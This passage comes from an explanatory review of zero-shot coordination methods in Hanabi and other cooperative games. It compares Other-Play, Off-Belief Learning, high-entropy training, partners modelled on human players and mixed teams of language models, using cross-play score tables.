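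Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties of this kind may explain the gap of about eight points between self-play and cross-play that Hu and colleagues found when they used Other-Play without the auxiliary task. If so, better optimisation would not close the gap. The agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card" fits this explanation. However, Treutlein and colleagues ran experiments only on lever games, so the explanation remains a conjecture for Hanabi.

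The proposed remedy is to change the problem so that designers may agree on the general ideas behind a learning method, but not on code, parameters or random seeds, and must each write their own program. Its proposers admit that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### Separate seeds and separate programs

Under this stricter definition, running one program with several seeds might overstate how well a method works, because all the agents share the same code. Wolski and colleagues tested this in 2026 with Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They created 22 versions of the training program that differed in details such as network type, learning rate schedule and weight initialisation. They trained eight agents with each version, 176 in all, then discarded the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even in self-play.

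Among the remaining versions, agents from the same program with different seeds averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different programs averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. For Other-Play in this game, testing across seeds gave almost the same result as testing across programs.

The Hanabi scores are roughly consistent with this. Other-Play agents with mixed network designs averaged 15.32 in Hu and colleagues' test, not far below the 16.88 that Muglich and colleagues found for agents that differed only in seed. But Wolski and colleagues studied one game and one underlying learning algorithm, and a single team wrote all the versions. Teams working from a written description might make different choices on larger matters, including which symmetries to use.

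## Later methods and new kinds of partner

Other-Play works only if its designers know a game's symmetries in advance, and it can't block private codes unrelated to those symmetries. Off-Belief Learning and high-entropy training don't need a list of symmetries. A small guessing game illustrates what these two methods are supposed to achieve.

### A free signal and a costly one

In a two-player game, Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or show Bob the pet, which loses 3. Either player can instead bail out, which ends the game and earns 1 point. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game with slightly different payoffs. This version comes from *High Entropy Regularization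 Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025).

Agents that train together learn to use the light and score 10. Nothing in the game favours "on means cat" over "on means dog", so separate training runs split between the two codes. Agents from different runs score 10 if their codes match and −10 if they clash, which averages zero. Showing the pet works better on average between strangers, scoring 7 with any sensible partner, because the partner can recognise the animal without a code.

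Hanabi players can name both the colour and the rank of a card with two hint tokens, or they can use a shared code that might need only one.

### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning breaks the feedback loop by which accidents grow into codes in self-play. An agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen them, whoever really did. But it plans on the assumption that everyone will follow the policy it is now learning, π₁, from this point on. The value of a situation is

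V(h) = E_{s ~ B₀(h)} [ V₁(s) ].

Here h is what the agent has observed, and B₀(h) gives the probability of each possible full history s if everyone had followed π₀ so far. V₁(s) is the expected score if everyone follows π₁ from s onward.

At level 1, π₀ acts at random. A random Alice switches the light on equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from the light and bails out for 1 point. If he sees the pet, he guesses correctly. Alice plans for this Bob, so she expects 1 point from using the light, 1 from bailing out and 7 from showing the pet. In the 2021 version of the game, where showing the pet lost 5 points, agents from ten separate runs all learned to show it. Agents that learned the best response to a random partner bailed out, because a random Bob guesses badly even when he can see the pet.

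Hu and colleagues prove that each choice of π₀ leads to exactly one π₁ in games where players take turns. The argument works backwards from the last turn. The last player's beliefs depend only on π₀, which settles the best action there, and this in turn settles the best action one turn earlier, and so on. (The method keeps a little randomness in its choices, which also settles ties.)

Hanabi has too many histories for an exact calculation, so a neural network learns from games played by π₀ to predict the agent's hidden cards. At each turn in training, the software replaces the agent's real hand with a predicted one, simulates the agent's action and its partner's reply, and trains the agent on the simulated result.

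At level 2, agents interpret past actions as if level-1 agents had chosen them, and each higher level does the same with the level below it. The table gives average two-player scores over five runs per method, with lost games scored as zero. The last column gives scores with an agent that learned to imitate people's moves on an online board game site.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitator of human play |
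| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 score of 20.92 estimates how well a team can do without any conventions. It is surprisingly high given how scarce hints are, and suggests that conventions add only the last three or four points to the score of a team that plans well. Level-1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. In another 28% of plays they knew only the rank, but Hu and colleagues found that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

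Conventions return at higher levels, but they do so in the same order across separate runs. Fukushima and colleagues measured the return of conventions by comparing how often played cards would be expected to fail, based on literal information alone, with how often they actually failed. The difference, which they call the convention gap, grew from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. At level 5, the cards agents played had a 24.1% chance of failing based on literal information, but only 2.4% failed.

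### High-entropy training

Forkel and colleagues reported in November 2025 that raising the entropy coefficient could make ordinary self-play do even better in cross-play. They used independent PPO, a standard actor-critic method in which each agent learns as if its partners were part of the environment. The coefficient, α, multiplies a bonus equal to the entropy of the agent's choice, −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. The bonus is highest when all actions are equally likely.

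| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play, higher α | Cross-play, higher α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The higher α was 0.05, except in five-player games, where it was 0.08. Each average comes from four training runs, or five runs for five-player games. At α = 0.01, the four-player agents score almost perfectly in self-play but do about as badly in cross-play as ACHA agents did in 2019. At α = 0.05, their self-play score is only a quarter of a point lower, and their cross-play score is nearly 24 points higher.

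The two-player cross-play score of 24.45 is also slightly higher than the 24.30 that Forkel and colleagues got from their own version of Off-Belief Learning. The simpler method took a little over 40 hours for one two-player run on a single graphics processor, while Off-Belief Learning took more than 240.

### Why randomness prevents private codes

Consider again the game in which two players each choose a or b and score 1 if they match. With an entropy bonus, exact learning can settle only where each action's probability is proportional to

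exp(Q/α),

where Q is the average score that follows from the action. Suppose that one player happens to choose a 60% of the time. For the other player, a is then worth 0.6 and b is worth 0.4. At α = 0.25, the formula gives a 69% chance of choosing a. That makes a more attractive to the first player too, and the pair ends up choosing it about 98% of the time. At α = 1, the same accident gives only a 55% chance of choosing a. The lean shrinks with each response until both players are back at 50%. The dividing line in this game is α = 0.5.

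Forkel and colleagues prove that every finite cooperative game has a threshold of this kind. Above it, learning reaches the same policy from any starting point, and swapping labels that the game treats alike doesn't change that policy. If swapping them did change it, the relabelled policy would be a second solution, but there is only one. Because every run reaches the same policy, the theorem also covers ties that Other-Play leaves open, such as whether to repeat or switch levers after a successful round.

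The theorem holds only if the bonus rewards randomness in the current choice alone. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a common variant, also rewards agents for reaching situations where they will act randomly later, so the theorem fails for it. For example, if agreeing on an arbitrary code leads to an extra round with ten meaningless options, a larger bonus gives agents more reason to agree on a code.

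High-entropy agents keep making mistakes because they act partly at random, which lowers their scores in a game with only three lives. After training, Forkel and colleagues make each agent always take its most likely action. The formula gives better actions higher probabilities, so the most likely action has the highest estimated score, even if the agent chose it only slightly more often in training. This step recovers most of the points lost to randomness in Hanabi.

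The theorem assumes that an agent stores separate probabilities for every possible history and follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. Real Hanabi agents use neural networks, take larger steps and estimate the direction from sample games. An earlier version of the paper also claimed to prove convergence with larger steps and noisy estimates. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part in an erratum because of a mistake in the proof, though they still believe the claim. The Hanabi scores don't depend on the withdrawn proof, but the theorem explains them less fully than it first seemed to.

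### Other settings still matter

The entropy coefficient works together with λ, a setting that controls how much training relies on the critic's estimates rather than on the points the agents go on to score. When λ is low, training relies heavily on the critic, and if the critic's estimates happen to be higher for one of two equivalent codes, the agents may adopt that code.

The main Hanabi experiments used λ = 0.9. With α still at 0.05, Forkel and colleagues got a two-player cross-play score of only 16.18 at λ = 0.8 and 7.94 at λ = 0.5, although self-play scores stayed above 24. At λ = 1, the self-play and cross-play scores were both 14.96.

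The same experiments cast some doubt on the size of the two-player improvement. Four runs at α = 0.01 and λ = 0.9 averaged 22.78 in cross-play, far above the 15.45 in the main results for what look like the same settings. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With only four runs, one or two unusual agents can change the average a lot. The results for three or more players are more convincing because cross-play scores at α = 0.01 were so low in those games.

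Network design also matters, since agents without memory needed a much higher α before separate runs became compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent that sees only its latest observation has to rely on very specialised conventions to communicate.

### Games where high entropy fails

A policy can be the same in every run and still be poor. In the cat-and-dog game, agents trained at α = 8.1 learn to show the pet when Alice must give up 3 points to do so. By the formula above, Bob guesses correctly 71% of the time after seeing the pet, guesses wrongly 6% of the time and otherwise bails out. This earns 6.7 points on average, or 3.7 after subtracting those 3 points, so showing the pet beats bailing out.

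If Alice loses 8 points for showing the pet, showing it to the same Bob is worth −1.3 points, so she does better by bailing out for 1. With a reliable Bob, showing the pet would earn her 2. Taking the most likely action after training can't fix this, because Alice has learned to prefer the wrong one. Forkel and colleagues found no value of α that worked. At lower values, the agents went back to using the light to send arbitrary codes.

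A similar problem arose in Yokai, the cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Self-play and cross-play scores matched only when α was so high that the agents could hardly learn. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, cross-play scores kept improving in some kitchens up to α = 0.5, ten times the value used for two-player Hanabi.

In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026), Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried high-entropy training in three more games. In the first, two players must pick the same card out of five. High-entropy agents from separate runs never did better than chance, even with α at 100,000, though no method could do better without a shared label or a view of what the partner is doing. The paper's own method succeeded because each agent can see where its partner's attention is.

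The other two games are fairer tests. In a foraging game where two agents must collect each apple together, higher entropy improved both self-play and cross-play scores and narrowed the gap between them, but didn't close it. In OvercookedV2, a harder version of Overcooked in which only one agent knows the recipe, agents trained with the best α for self-play scored 208.6 in self-play and 120.6 in cross-play. The best cross-play score at any α was 125.3, compared with 116.8 for Other-Play and 132.2 for the paper's own method, though the uncertainties overlap. The near-perfect result in Hanabi therefore doesn't carry over to cooperative games in general.

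### Partners modelled on human players

Forkel and colleagues paired their Hanabi agents only with agents trained by the same method, sometimes with a different α. Human players bring conventions they learned elsewhere, and testing with people is slow and hard to repeat. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues therefore built artificial stand-ins for human players.

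For the two-player game, the stand-ins first learned to imitate moves from 101,096 games on hanab.live. With imitation alone, they often lost all their lives after reaching positions that were rare in the data. They were then trained further through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour. The finished stand-ins averaged 22.8 points with each other and with themselves, and their most likely move matched the human's in 63% of unseen positions.

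The researchers keep the stand-ins on a server so that nobody can train against them, and released 1,858 two-player games for others to learn from. These are the first two-player results, with lost games scored as zero:

| Method | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Training with an imitator of the released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Training with a varied population of self-play agents | 14.01 | 16 |
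| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation followed by restrained self-play | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with human conventions in its prompt | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |
| Imitation of the released games alone | 2.12 | 0 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, played 100 games with each prompt. The other agents played 1,000.

Off-Belief Learning came first without using human games. Its agents at least start from the literal meaning of hints, which human players also understand. The Other-Play agent's median of 19 is much higher than its mean, so it probably played many games well and lost all its lives in many others. Other-Play agents had averaged 21.77 with one another in the 2021 tests, so good cross-play within a method again did not reliably predict good play with other partners. High-entropy training's Hanabi agents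 have a better cross-play score but no result on this test, so their advantage may not carry over to other partners.

The self-play agent's score of 10.16 is poor but well above the near-zero scores from 2019. It comes from a single training run, which isn't enough to establish how well self-play agents usually do with human-like partners. Dizdarević and colleagues had also not yet tested the human stand-ins with people, and an agent that plays well with stand-ins for hanab.live's practised players may not play well with casual ones.

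### What people infer from their partners

In real games, people seem to look for more than the literal meaning of a program's hints, and how well this works depends on the program. Fukushima and colleagues calculated convention gaps using records from a 2017 study in which 228 people played with three hand-written programs. The gap was 16.4 percentage points for people playing with programs and 26.2 for human pairs. For pairs of rule-based programs it was −0.6, mostly because those programs rarely played a card unless it was certain to succeed.

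Two of the programs in the 2017 study chose hints by considering what the person would do in response. The third gave informative hints without considering this. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards that would be expected to fail 38% to 41% of the time based on literal information alone. The actual failure rates were 14.4% and 17.6% with the two programs that considered the response, and 34.4% with the third. The difference also held when the same person played with more than one program, so it isn't just due to different people playing with different programs.

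People playing with the programs did worst on cards that no hint had pointed to. When two people played together, 22.3% of their plays of such cards failed, compared with the 68.5% expected from literal information alone. When people played with the programs, 84.3% failed, compared with an expected 72.2%. People may have read meaning into the programs' actions that wasn't there, but the records aren't enough to confirm this, and two people supplied more than half of the human plays.

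In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students each play two games with another person, two with the hand-written program Piers and two with a Rainbow agent. The students rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. Human partners averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4.

After playing but before giving their ratings, the students learned whether a partner was human. This could have affected the small difference in ratings between people and Piers, but it doesn't easily explain the large one between the two programs. The result fits Siu and colleagues' earlier finding that people preferred SmartBot to an Other-Play agent.

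It isn't evidence about self-play, however, because this Rainbow agent had trained with Piers. It therefore had the weakness that Canaan and colleagues found in agents trained with a single hand-written partner. The students rated their own contribution about equally high with all three partners, so they don't seem to have blamed themselves when cooperation went badly.

### Mixed teams of language models

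Language models learn about Hanabi from training text that includes rules, strategy advice and a great deal of ordinary human communication, rather than from scratch in self-play, so different models may start with similar ideas about what a hint is for. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, January 2026) tested 17 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, in teams of two to five. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points with copies of themselves, depending on the prompt and the number of players. Much stronger models have appeared since.

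When Ramesh and colleagues mixed two language models in a team, the team's score fell between the scores each model got with copies of itself. In 2019, by contrast, mixed teams scored far below both agents' self-play scores. But the language models had less room to fall, since their self-play scores were lower. Their teams also kept their points after losing all three lives, which hides collapses that strict scoring would expose.

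The evidence is also limited, since even the scores for unmixed teams come from only ten games for each model, prompt and team size, compared with 1,000 games per pair in 2019. It suggests that these models don't depend on private codes as ACHA agents did, but it isn't enough to measure how much a model's score drops when its partner is a different model.
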